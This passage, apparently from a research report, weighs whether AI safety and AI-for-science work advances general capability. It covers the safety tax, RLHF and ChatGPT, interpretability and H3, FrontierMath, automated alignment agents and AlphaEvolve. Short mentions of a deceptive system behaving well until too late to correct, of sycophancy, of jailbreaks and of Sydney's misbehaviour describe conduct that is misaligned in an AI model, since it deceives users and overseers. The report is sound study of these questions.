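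Huang and colleagues conclude that this way of building models seems to make a trade-off between reasoning and safety unavoidable. Their results for other models fit this conclusion less well. SafeChain lowered the science score of LIMO-32B, another reasoning model, from 49.5% to 41.4% without making it safer, as its share of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. A reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek lost only one point on the same science test. The researchers suggest that it lost less because a related model had written the SafeChain responses, so the text resembled its own.

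Under that explanation, unfamiliar training text causes the tax, and better methods could reduce it. Huang and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and did not mix in reasoning problems to preserve the model's skills. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* lists several later attempts to reduce the tax, such as freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning. *SAVeR²* trains a model briefly by imitation, then by reinforcement learning on moderately difficult questions. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, earlier remedies reduced the tax but left a small loss.

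### Safety documents in pretraining

Developers usually add safety training after pretraining. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested starting it during pretraining. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and made about 1% of the text synthetic documents in which AI systems face a tempting harmful choice and decline it. The share of harmful choices fell from 45% to 9% on questions about such situations, and from 40% to 6% on questions the documents did not cover.

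To measure the tax, the researchers gave all the models the same later training and then tested them on seven capability benchmarks. The creators of the main pretraining dataset had used four of these benchmarks to tune it, and the averages below show those four separately from the other three.

| When the safety documents were added | Four tuned benchmarks | Three other benchmarks | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
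| Never | 59.8% | 35.3% | 49% |
| Throughout pretraining | 52.5% | 34.3% | 45% |
| Only in the last tenth of training | 56.3% | 35.0% | 47% |
| Only in a short extra stage at the end | 57.3% | 34.3% | 47% |

Tice and colleagues call the loss in capability minimal and suggest that adding almost any text to a carefully tuned dataset might lower scores on the benchmarks it was tuned for. The table supports this explanation, since most of the loss is on those benchmarks. A better test would be to add the same quantity of documents on an unrelated subject. The team trained a model on documents about misbehaving AI systems, which could have served as a partial control, but left it out of the main capability comparison.

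Their description of the individual results is a little generous. They write that MMLU scores stayed largely consistent, yet both models that received the documents late scored 47%, compared with 53% for the original. Each version comes from a single training run, because every run took about 20,000 hours of computing on high-end chips. Nobody knows how much the scores would vary between identical runs. The experiment gives no sign of a positive spillover, but it can't distinguish a small loss of capability from no loss.

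### From mathematics to other tasks

Work on AI for mathematics or science raises the same question as safety training. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, examined it in two stages. They began with more than 20 published models that had done well in mathematics, and measured how far the gains carried over with a transferability index:

index = 100 × (average relative gain on other tasks) / (average relative gain in mathematics)

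A relative gain is the change divided by the original model's score. If a model improves by 50% in mathematics and by 10% elsewhere, its index is 20. A negative index means the model got worse elsewhere.

According to the paper's summary, most of the models failed to transfer their gains to other domains. In the detailed results, all nine models trained by supervised fine-tuning got worse at tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions or answering questions in a conversation, but eight of them improved on other reasoning tasks, including science questions, programming and planning. All six models trained by reinforcement learning improved on other reasoning tasks, and five of them also improved on tasks that need little reasoning.

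This comparison could mislead because the models had different starting points. Most of the supervised models started from models that could already follow instructions and so had more ability to lose, whereas the reinforcement learning models started from base models, which had more room to improve. To control for this, Huan and colleagues trained copies of a single base model, Qwen3-14B, on the same 47,000 mathematics problems.

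For supervised fine-tuning, a larger Qwen model solved the problems, and the copy learned to imitate its correct solutions. The team made one version with long chains of thought and one without. For reinforcement learning, the copy wrote its own solutions and received a reward when its final answer was right.

| Average score | Original | Imitation, long reasoning | Imitation, short answers | Reinforcement learning |
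|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 44.1 | 51.0 |
| Little reasoning needed | 45.7 | 21.1 | 29.0 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores behind that figure average 51.0.)

Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone raised the average score in every group. The programming score rose from 29.7 to 40.6, and the score on graduate-level science questions rose from 42.6 to 57.7. This is the clearest positive spillover in any of these experiments, and it came from training on a scientific subject.

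But the averages exaggerate some of the changes. The original model scored 10.7 on ACPBench, a multiple-choice test of planning, while all three trained versions scored above 65. A score of 10.7 is probably worse than guessing, so the original may have failed to give its answers in a usable form. Without ACPBench, the average for other reasoning rises from 36.6 to 46.2 with reinforcement learning but only to 37.5 with long imitation, so almost all of the apparent transfer from imitation disappears.

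Format may also explain some of the losses. On a test of whether statements are factual or made up, the long-reasoning version's score fell from 35.7 to 2.3. A model that had only forgotten facts would still get many questions right by chance.

The researchers examined the models' word choices to find the cause. When asked for a resignation email, the reinforcement learning version produced 14 tokens that the original would have ranked differently, and the imitation version produced 158, including many repetitions of "Wait". Imitation had taught the model to deliberate over a simple email. Reinforcement learning makes successful answers that the model already gives more likely, so it is less likely to change anything else.

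The training settings may explain part of this contrast. The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters, was fifty times higher for imitation. The experiment would be more convincing if the team had also tried a lower rate. Still, the pattern held when they used a broader set of 232,000 examples that included chemistry and business. The index for tasks needing little reasoning was 38.9 with reinforcement learning and −56.6 with imitation.

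The index can be misleading when a model gains little in mathematics, because it divides by that gain. The version that imitated short answers improved less than the one trained with reinforcement learning, but its gain in mathematics was so small that its index for other reasoning was 741.5, compared with 79.6 for reinforcement learning. Readers need the actual change in scores to judge a spillover.

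These findings also bear on the safety tax, because Huang and colleagues measured large losses after supervised fine-tuning, the method that did the most damage here. Repeating their experiment with reinforcement learning would help show whether the safety goal or the training method caused the losses.

### Values and law in a larger model

The information company Thomson Reuters has published results for a model much closer to the frontier. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) started with Qwen3.5-397B, an open model with 397 billion parameters. They trained one version, Snowdon, with the aim of changing its values, and gave another, Thomson, further training for legal and tax work. The company is reporting on its own product. Thomson also learned to use software tools and carry out long research tasks, so its results don't isolate the effect of legal training.

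| General tests | Qwen3.5-397B | Snowdon (values) | Thomson (law and tax) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine | 73.5 | 75.3 | 76.7 |
| Long documents | 53.0 | 74.6 | 75.3 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 40.9 | 39.9 |
| Average without long documents | 76.0 | 75.4 | 76.9 |

Both versions seem to have gained general capability, which Chen and colleagues say they had not expected outside their target subjects, but most of the gain comes from a single test on which the original model was unusually weak. Without that test, Thomson is 0.9 points better than the original and Snowdon is 0.6 points worse. The smaller models in the same report, whose original had no weakness with long documents, show similar changes, with a gain of 0.6 for law and tax and a loss of 0.3 for values.

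Training for values also had mixed effects on Snowdon's safety. Its score for political neutrality rose from 51.5 to 85.3, while its score on adversarial safety tests fell from 95.9 to 78.8. Calculating a safety tax from these results requires first deciding whether the training made the model safer.

### Effects outside the experiment

The effect on frontier models remains uncertain even after tests on a model of this size. In Anthropic's experiment, training reduced capability in small models and increased it in large ones, so the effect can reverse as models grow. A stronger model may lose less because it learns the new behaviour with smaller changes, or gain less because it already does reliably what the training would bring out. To measure the effect at the frontier, researchers would need a leading model from before and after its safety training, and the money to train suitable controls.

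A test of one model also cannot measure what happens when other companies adopt the method. Training on human feedback later spread through the industry, and OpenAI's 2022 scores could not have measured the consequences. Such a test also misses the effect of staff who learn a technique on a safety project and then apply it to other work.

Such experiments also leave out the income a model earns. Training the largest InstructGPT took about 1.6% of the computing used to train GPT-3, and people strongly preferred its answers to customers' requests over GPT-3's. An experiment that measured only the losses in translation and reading would show an alignment tax, even if sales of the model helped pay for a more capable successor.

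## Safety research later used to build more capable systems

Case histories can trace how a method is used after other people adopt it. For each case, it helps to ask why the researchers did the work, what they published, who used it to make AI more capable, and what would probably have happened without the work. Most disagreement is about the last question.

### Human feedback and ChatGPT

Paul Christiano worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, and explained why in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He thought training on people's judgements was the simplest plausible way to align AI. He expected simple versions to run into trouble, because consequences are hard to judge and a deceptive system might behave well until it was too late to correct it. But before 2017, most researchers he talked to took no interest in these problems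 because they thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical. He wanted a working version that would encourage people to study and fix these problems.

The first project succeeded and OpenAI published it. Geoffrey Irving then built a larger team to apply the method to language models, and the team finished its first project in 2019. Christiano took over the team and published a follow-up that seemed ready for use in products. Some of these safety researchers began putting the method into OpenAI's products, in the effort that led to InstructGPT.

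OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users two months later, according to a Reuters report quoted in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Everyone in that discussion accepted that OpenAI had used human feedback but disagreed about how much of ChatGPT's success it explained.

One critic called reinforcement learning from human feedback the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capability as an extra $10 billion of investment, because it raised OpenAI's value and set off a race between Google and Microsoft. Paul Christiano replied that the underlying model had improved significantly since GPT-3 and that ChatGPT was much easier for people to use. He thought a chatbot trained to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect.

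The commenters looked for evidence in two earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI seems to have trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that human reviewers had rated highly, while it trained text-davinci-003 by reinforcement learning with a reward model. Christiano considered text-davinci-003 a modest improvement, but users' impressions varied, and the two models may also have had different training data. Human ratings shaped both models, so even a perfect comparison would test only the reinforcement learning step. A small difference would support Christiano's view that other methods could replace reinforcement learning, but it wouldn't show that OpenAI could have managed without human ratings.

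Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, seemed to offer another test in early 2023. The critic relied on an outsider's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and called the badly behaved result economically unviable. Another commenter answered that Sydney repeated itself in a way that older models trained without RLHF did not, so Microsoft may just have trained it poorly. One participant suggested that imitation is nearly as good as reinforcement learning at producing good answers but worse at preventing bad ones. If so, tests of average performance understate the commercial value of human feedback, because a few terrible answers may be enough to stop a company from releasing a chatbot.

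The participants also estimated how much sooner powerful AI would arrive as a result.

| What the estimate covers | Who made it | Time brought forward |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's own work on RLHF and early language models, 2017–2020 | Christiano | A few days |
| The release of ChatGPT | Christiano | 1–4 weeks |
| The release of ChatGPT | The critic | 8–16 weeks |

Christiano called the first figure a wild guess. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over the period, and 0.3% of four years is about four days.

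A single assumption could account for the gap between the two estimates for ChatGPT. The critic put total investment in AI at $200–500 billion a year, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2–5%, and Christiano was willing to accept that. But the critic assumed that this money would go more directly towards very general AI than most AI investment does, and so would matter three to five times as much. Multiplying Christiano's one to four weeks by three to five gives three to 20 weeks. The critic also gave some weight to a less likely but much larger effect on competition between companies.

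Neither figure measures the effect of human feedback alone. The critic attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to human feedback, which would be at least four to eight weeks. Christiano would attribute a much smaller share.

Christiano was confident that somebody else would have developed the method. He pointed to John Schulman, who was already an expert in reinforcement learning and whose team, he believed, had built ChatGPT. The critic replied that Schulman was partly motivated by safety, and asked for examples of human-feedback teams with no connection to Christiano. Apart from OpenAI, the critic knew only of Anthropic, where many of the same people worked. Independent teams would be good evidence for Christiano's view, but their absence before 2022 could mean either that other companies didn't think the method was worth pursuing or that they didn't yet have a product that needed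 it.

Another commenter argued that the safety researchers achieved nothing if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm by advancing capability if others would not have. The reply was that doing something earlier or differently also has effects, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits.

But Christiano conceded that most of the harder research he had wanted to build on human feedback, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, did not work well at the scale of GPT-3. He had expected it to become interesting with much smaller models, and said he was wrong by a factor of about 100. Safety researchers could perhaps have lost little by waiting for others to develop RLHF. He also thought the best argument that this work did harm was about safety-minded people helping to train language models at all, rather than about RLHF in particular.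 That kind of spillover depends on skilled staff, so it would be easy to miss in a history of methods.

### Interpretability and the H3 design

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to identify the procedures that a neural network has learned. Anthropic's researchers found one in parts of language models they named induction heads. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts that the word that followed it there will come next. If a document mentions "Harry Potter" and later has "Harry", the induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Potter" next.

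In December 2022 another group published H3 ("Hungry Hungry Hippos"), a new design for language models, and credited the work on induction heads as an inspiration. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* presents this as a real example of safety research helping to build more capable systems, a worry that had until then been mostly theoretical.

Most language models use attention, which compares each token (a word or part of a word) with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. H3 instead uses state space models, which carry information forward through the text in a compressed form. The computation they need grows only slightly faster than the length of the text, so a model can handle longer documents.

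The published credit shows that H3's designers used an idea from interpretability, but not that they needed it. Any replacement for attention must be able to look up earlier words, and they might have found a weakness there through ordinary testing. One researcher in the discussion thought that H3 should hardly change anyone's opinion. Others had credited interpretability for capability advances before, but as far as the researcher knew, none of those advances had contributed to the best models. The researcher also noted that few new capability ideas last, so each case is weak evidence, but a single idea that did last could have a very large effect.

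Concern about H3 helped prompt *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, which asks whether publishing such findings could advance capability faster than alignment. The post concludes that there is no general answer, and that researchers should weigh how much a particular finding would help capability against how much it would help alignment. Anthropic has described a similar policy of judging each release separately, with a formal review for difficult cases. One commenter on the post questioned whether the field needs special caution, arguing that researchers in any field have reason to withhold a result if they strongly suspect it advances capability.

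The H3 case shows a difficulty with deciding case by case whether to publish safety research. A description of how existing models copy words does not look like a proposal for a new model. Researchers can recognise a training method that raises test scores before they publish it, but they can't easily foresee which explanation will give someone else an idea for a new model.

By 2026 researchers were using interpretability techniques directly in training. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop safety training for other models. To reduce sycophancy, some agents adjusted a model's internal activity to get less flattering answers, then trained the model on those answers. To make models resist jailbreaks, agents edited an internal pattern associated with refusal.

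*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes a use closer to capability. They asked AI agents to train a strong model from a weaker model's unreliable labels. One agent searched the strong model's internal activity for a pattern that seemed to distinguish true from false, and used it to decide which labels to trust. Combined with other techniques, this recovered 93% of the accuracy that would otherwise have been lost by training on the weak labels. The models were small and the purpose was safety, but anyone who lacks good labels could use the same technique to train more accurate models.

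### Benchmarks that became targets

GPQA's graduate-level science questions are useful for research on AI oversight because a supervisor without the right training can't easily check the answers. But experts supplied the correct answers, so a program can grade any model in minutes. This also makes GPQA a convenient capability test.

Some researchers now train models specifically to do well on GPQA. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) made it one of seven targets for AI agents. Each agent receives a small base model, one target and ten hours on a single high-end chip, and has to raise the model's score without training on the test questions. One agent got Google's Gemma-3-4B to 33% on GPQA, compared with 31% for the version that Google had trained for users. Guessing would score 25%, so neither model knew much science, but the example shows that a benchmark made for safety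 research can become a target for improving capability.

GPQA probably made little difference to AI capability, because another test, perhaps a somewhat worse one, would have taken its place. Developers need hard tests with clear answers, and somebody could have built one from the many existing science exams.

FrontierMath is a more contested case, even though it was always meant to measure capability. The research organisation Epoch AI built it to help the public and the AI community understand how good leading models are at advanced mathematics. Some critics said contributors had expected their problems to be used to warn of dangerous progress, not to help a company make that progress.

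According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns the benchmark's 300 core problems. OpenAI could see the problems and solutions, except the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch was preparing as an independent check. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems and answers with others.

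Epoch AI also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 but received permission only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December. The contract allowed Epoch to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was paying for the work, but many did not know. Epoch accepted that it should have told them more systematically.

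There is no public evidence that OpenAI used FrontierMath to make a model more capable. Epoch's staff said they had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems, and an OpenAI researcher denied that the company had used them to guide o3's development. One contributor asked how anyone could check whether OpenAI had kept such a promise.

Critics also pointed out that a company can benefit from a test without training on it. Its researchers can run the test on hundreds of experimental models and keep the methods that score best. This helps development much more than a single score for each finished product, so it matters whether a company holds the problems itself or has to ask someone else to run the test.

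But the problems were probably too hard at first for the benchmark to be much use in development. When it appeared, the best models solved about 2% of its 300 problems. Researchers can't use a test to find the better of two training methods when almost every model scores zero on it. The benchmark would have become more useful for development as models improved, and OpenAI reported a score of about 25% for o3.

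Epoch had approached several possible funders, so without OpenAI's money FrontierMath might still have been built, but smaller or later. OpenAI could still have paid mathematicians to write problems for its private use, and the public would then have learned less. The advantage that exclusive access gave OpenAI is therefore a more worrying spillover than the existence of the problems.

Epoch AI chose different terms for a later collection of unsolved problems. On its *FrontierMath* page for that collection, it offers the programs that check proposed solutions to anyone who pays a fee, and promises not to give any company exclusive access. This removes the unfair advantage, but the programs can still help developers build more capable systems, because reinforcement learning needs a way to mark answers automatically. The effect is limited because a small set of problems provides little training.

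### AI agents that do alignment research

In the most recent case, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic notes that leading AI models already help to develop their successors. It asks whether they can speed up alignment research as much, in the hope that safety work will then keep pace with advances in capability.

Wen and colleagues had run the first test of this, on the problem of training a strong model from a weaker model's labels. It stands in for a future in which people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They measured success by

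performance gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (student trained on true labels − weak teacher)

If the weak teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on true labels is right 80% of the time, a student that learns from the teacher and reaches 75% has recovered 0.75 of the gap. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, recovered 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. When another of the agents' methods was then tried on a production model, the improvement was half a point, which was within the noise.

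The measure reflects capability, since it counts how accurately the student answers. The agents optimised it on judgements about which chat replies people prefer, and the researchers then tried two of the resulting methods on mathematics and programming. A general solution would help people supervise stronger systems, but it would also let developers train models on subjects where good labels are scarce, even for purposes unrelated to safety.

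Chen and colleagues gave their agents goals that are easier to separate from capability. They chose ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and susceptibility to jailbreaks, and ran five agents at a time on each, using Claude Opus 4.8. An agent proposes a training method, trains a small model for about 30 minutes, sees its scores on several safety benchmarks and tries again, for up to 48 hours. For each benchmark the score is

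share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The agents try to maximise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any share is zero. With shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0, the ordinary average would be 0.6, but the geometric mean is 0. So an agent can't succeed by improving some benchmarks and ignoring another.

Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. These methods also worked on larger models and on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The agents' best method beat the best human one on the seven failures for which human safety researchers proposed methods. This comparison favours the agents, because the researchers had up to eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' result is the best of about 150 attempts.

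The experiment provides little evidence about capability externalities because it checks only for losses in capability. Chen and colleagues rejected a method if it clearly lowered a model's score on tests of knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. Suppose the original model's 95% interval on one test is 57–63% and the trained model's is 52–58%. The intervals overlap, so the method passes despite a probable loss of five points. A method that raised the score by ten points would also pass, and the check would not distinguish it from one that changed nothing.

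The larger spillover would come from the agents themselves. They propose a method, train a model and check the score, and this procedure works equally well with capability benchmarks in place of safety benchmarks. PostTrainBench does almost exactly this. The table gives weighted averages over its seven targets and four small base models.

| Version of the small models | Average score |
|---|---|
| Base models, no examples in the prompt | 7.5% |
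| After training by Claude Sonnet 4.5 (released September 2025) | 9.9% |
| After training by Claude Opus 4.5 (released November 2025) | 17.1% |
| Base models, a few examples in the prompt | 18.1% |
| After training by Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% |
| Developers' own trained versions | 51.1% |

Opus 4.6, the model behind Wen and colleagues' agents, was also the best at capability training of the models that Rank and colleagues tested. A few examples in the prompt lift the base models to 18.1% with no training, so its lead is less impressive than it seems. Much of what the agents taught was probably how to answer in the expected form.

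Newer models have done better. In *TrainExplorer* (2026), Opus 4.8, which Chen and colleagues used for their agents, raised the score of one of these base models from 4.5% to 30.8%. This closed about 65% of the gap to the developer's own version, which scored 44.8%. Opus 4.8 can therefore do useful post-training for safety or for capability, at least on small models and fixed tests.

Capability researchers may have learned to automate post-training without help from alignment researchers. Rank and colleagues published PostTrainBench in March 2026, a month before Anthropic announced its automated alignment researchers. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several other systems that make agents better at post-training, for example by letting them share discoveries or giving them a fixed sequence of steps. These systems resemble the software Anthropic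 built around its own agents, but the ideas are fairly obvious, and capability researchers had good reason to try them.

Anthropic has released that software so that others can align their own models. The parts that seem to matter most are not specific to safety. When Chen and colleagues stopped the agents from reading one another's results, the agents closed 17.1% of the gap on sycophancy, down from 23.3%. Without the initial survey of earlier research, they closed 20.7%, down from 29.4%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the differences may partly be luck. A capability researcher could adopt both features by changing the benchmarks and the reading list. The release probably saves that researcher some engineering work, but the spillover is small because many similar systems exist.

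A more serious concern is that the same agents may advance capability more than safety. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment could improve more slowly because feedback on capability is easier to get. An agent can check a mathematical answer in seconds, while some alignment failures may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days. If alignment does improve more slowly, each improvement in automated research would widen the gap between capability and safety, even if safety researchers made the improvement and used it first.

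### How common such cases are

Nobody appears to have published a count of how often capability papers build on safety papers. A citation study could supply one, but it would count H3 as a case because its creators cited work on induction heads, whether or not they needed that work. It would also miss any company that used a safety method in a product without publishing anything. Researchers would have to read the citing papers to see whether they used the earlier result or only mentioned it, then do the same for papers that cite a comparison group of work with no safety purpose.

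Until someone does this, the evidence consists of cases in which someone noticed and discussed a possible spillover. Such cases can establish that spillovers happen and how, for instance through a company's own staff or an unexpected reader, but not how often, since nobody writes a case study of a safety paper that capability researchers ignored. The cases also leave out spillovers that companies didn't disclose. Much of the evidence comes from people and organizations assessing their own work, as Christiano, Epoch and Anthropic do here.

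Choosing papers at random would avoid the selection problem but could miss rare papers with large effects. Suppose one safety paper in 500 brings powerful AI forward by 20 days and the rest have no effect. The average effect is then 0.04 days, or about an hour, per paper. Studying only the famous paper would give an estimate of 20 days, while a random sample of 50 papers would have about a 90% chance of missing it and showing no effect.

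Researchers might learn more by working backwards from today's leading models, listing the methods those models most depend on and finding out how many came from safety work. One commenter in the dispute over human feedback started such a list. Language researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind most language models, and Alec Radford at OpenAI introduced generative pretraining with no connection to alignment. Human feedback would be an entry from safety research. A complete list would also show how much of recent progress has other origins, though companies no longer publish everything they do to train their best models.

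## Spillovers from AI for science and cyber defence

Projects in science and cyber defence can advance general AI capability in several ways. Developers of general models might borrow methods from a specialised model such as AlphaFold. An AI system that makes discoveries might find a cheaper way to train AI. A scientific programme might bring AI companies money, data or computing power they would not otherwise have had.

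In many recent cases, however, the developer built a general model first and then applied it to mathematics, biology or software security. A result in one of these fields may show how capable the model is without having made it more capable. We therefore need to ask whether the scientific or defensive goal led the developer to build the capability.

### Specialised models

AlphaFold is the best-known specialised model in science. Google DeepMind built it to predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. According to Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026), AlphaFold solved this half-century-old problem in 2021.

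AlphaFold can't write a program or answer a question about history, so its success did not itself raise general capability. Its methods could have done so if developers had put them into language models, but AlphaFold mostly borrowed methods from other areas of AI. The 2021 version uses attention, the central operation of the transformer, which language researchers had introduced four years earlier. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, uses diffusion, which image generators had already made popular. Most of Google DeepMind's own additions exploit facts about proteins and would not improve a chatbot. For example, when two amino acids touch, evolution often changes them together, so comparing related proteins gives clues about their shape.

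A large spillover of methods is therefore unlikely. AlphaFold may still have helped Google DeepMind recruit researchers and win support for its other work, but this effect is hard to separate from that of the company's other successes.

In mathematics, general models have replaced some specialised ones. Google DeepMind's AlphaTensor was a specialised neural network that searched for faster ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers). *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that the company's later system, AlphaEvolve, uses a general language model instead. The same shift happened at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students. Google DeepMind reached the silver-medal standard in 2024 with AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry, which combined a language model with search algorithms. In 2025 OpenAI reported a gold-medal score from a general-purpose reasoning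 model. An OpenAI researcher said the model had received "very little IMO-specific work", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025).

These cases would count as spillovers if general models had needed ideas from the specialised ones. OpenAI credited its result to new general techniques in reinforcement learning and to letting the model think for hours. It gave no technical details, so outsiders can't tell whether its researchers borrowed anything from AlphaProof.

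### Discoveries that speed up AI development

AlphaEvolve, a system that searches for better programs, provides the most direct evidence of a discovery system making AI development cheaper. According to Google Cloud, language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and an evolutionary algorithm selects the best versions as starting points for the next round. The system can therefore work only on problems where a computer can score the answers, which include many mathematical problems and improving the code that trains AI models.

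Google applied AlphaEvolve to a kernel (a small, heavily used piece of code) that multiplies matrices during Gemini's training. The kernel became 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%, according to Google DeepMind (2025).

The two figures differ so much because the kernel does only a small part of the work. If it takes up a share f of the training time and becomes s times as fast, then

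time saved = f × (1 − 1/s)

With s = 1.23, the expression in brackets is 0.187. A total saving of 1% therefore means that f was about 0.053, so the kernel took roughly 5% of the training time. Reducing the kernel's time to zero would have saved only about 5%.

A 1% saving matters less the faster the field is already moving. If the computing power available for training a leading model quadruples every year, it grows by 1% in less than three days, so AlphaEvolve's improvement brings each later model forward by about that long. The saving is worth a lot of money to a company that trains models on Google's scale, but it is small compared with the rest of the growth.

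Repeated savings would matter more. If Google found another 1% every month, the growth rate itself would rise by about 9% under the same assumption. The question is then whether AlphaEvolve made a few easy improvements or can keep finding them. Google DeepMind (2026) gave further results a year later, but they mostly concern other systems:

- In Spanner, Google's database, AlphaEvolve reduced the amount of extra data written to storage by 20%.
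- Ideas from AlphaEvolve for compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions, cut the storage that software takes up by nearly 9%.
- The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest transformer models.

Klarna's gain looks far more impressive than Google's probably in part because Klarna, as a payments company, had spent less effort on tuning its training code, which left more for AlphaEvolve to improve. The gain also applies to only one company's model, so it is weak evidence about the frontier.

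In 2025, AlphaEvolve also proposed a change to a circuit in Google's next AI chip, and engineers adopted it after tests confirmed that the circuit still worked correctly. Google says that a scheduling rule from AlphaEvolve recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. Those resources also run services such as search and email, so the figure does not measure how much more computing AI researchers received.

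All these numbers come from Google or its customer. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* and Google Cloud repeat the original figures without checking them. The figures are plausible, since Google can measure a kernel's speed precisely, but they do not show what Google's engineers would have achieved in the same time without AlphaEvolve.

It is also debatable whether the gains count as a capability externality. Google deliberately applied AlphaEvolve to Gemini's training code, so the savings were not a by-product of research in mathematics. But the same tool serves both purposes, so anyone who funds improvements to AlphaEvolve for mathematics also funds a better way to speed up AI training, whether or not they intend to.

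### The Genesis Mission

The largest public programme of AI for science is the US Genesis Mission, which the Department of Energy leads. President Trump launched it in November 2025 with an executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), in which he compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project.

The department has to build a platform that connects supercomputers, AI agents, models for particular scientific fields, and data from government and companies. PYMNTS reports deadlines of 90 days to catalogue the available computing resources, 120 days to assemble the first data and models, and 270 days to show a first working version. Since then, the government and companies have announced funding.

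| Date | Amount | Source and purpose |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Over $320 million | Energy Department, for the programme's AI capabilities |
| July 2026 | Over $5 billion | About 20 federal agencies, for research, data and facilities |
| October 2026 | $159 million | Energy Department, for 12 larger projects |
| October 2026 | $2.4 billion | Companies, in AI tools and computing credits |

The first figure comes from ExecutiveGov's *DOE Unveils Genesis Mission Consortium* (2026), the second from FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026), the third from ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* (2026), and the fourth from Wilkinson's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (2026). The amounts may overlap, so adding them could double-count some contributions.

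In the last row, companies including Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are putting resources into the programme, which doesn't fit the simple account that AI companies use science to raise public money. The companies may still gain overall, because a credit probably costs them less than its face value and scientists who learn to work with a product may later pay for it. But that benefit is indirect and depends on future sales.

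Most of the 12 larger projects would do little to improve a general model. They include work on geothermal reservoirs, rare-earth elements, enzymes and particle accelerators. Two are closer to AI development. Fermilab, a physics laboratory, wants to shorten chip design from months to minutes, and Argonne National Laboratory will use AI to write and check software for supercomputers. Fermilab's chips are designed for extreme cold and intense radiation, which are not found in data centres, but a faster way to design them could also help makers of AI chips. MeriTalk's *Federal Agencies Commit More Than $5B for Genesis Mission* mentions another relevant effort, on semiconductor materials and manufacturing.

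Data could matter more than money. The National Science Foundation is spending $100 million on datasets for AI, which it compares to the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured protein structures that made AlphaFold possible. That archive greatly improved a narrow model without producing a general one. Detailed records of how scientists plan experiments and correct their mistakes, for example, could have wider effects. The effect would depend on whether AI companies are allowed to train their general models on what they see through the programme.

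Unlike safetywashing, the programme's language can make fairly narrow science look like an advance in the most general kind of AI. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) describes the awards as advancing "Super Intelligence (SI) for science" and counts 297 projects in the first year. The label does not make a project to predict the behaviour of enzymes a step towards general superintelligence.

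### Science programmes at AI companies

An AI company's own science programme is more likely to affect its general models, because the same company trains them. For example, Anthropic says in *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026) that its work in the life sciences has included improving its models' capabilities. Anthropic's *Claude Science (beta)* describes Claude Science as an app that runs on the same Claude models that other customers use. If Anthropic trains those models to do better at biology, everyone who uses them gets the result.

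Anthropic also bought the start-up Coefficient Bio for about $400 million in stock and set up a laboratory for physical experiments, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program* (2026). Its head of life sciences told Reuters that the company sees biology as by far its biggest opportunity to benefit the world. One person familiar with the laboratory said Anthropic also wants Claude to direct robots through experiments with little human help. Such long projects require planning, error correction and the use of unfamiliar tools, skills that are also useful outside biology.

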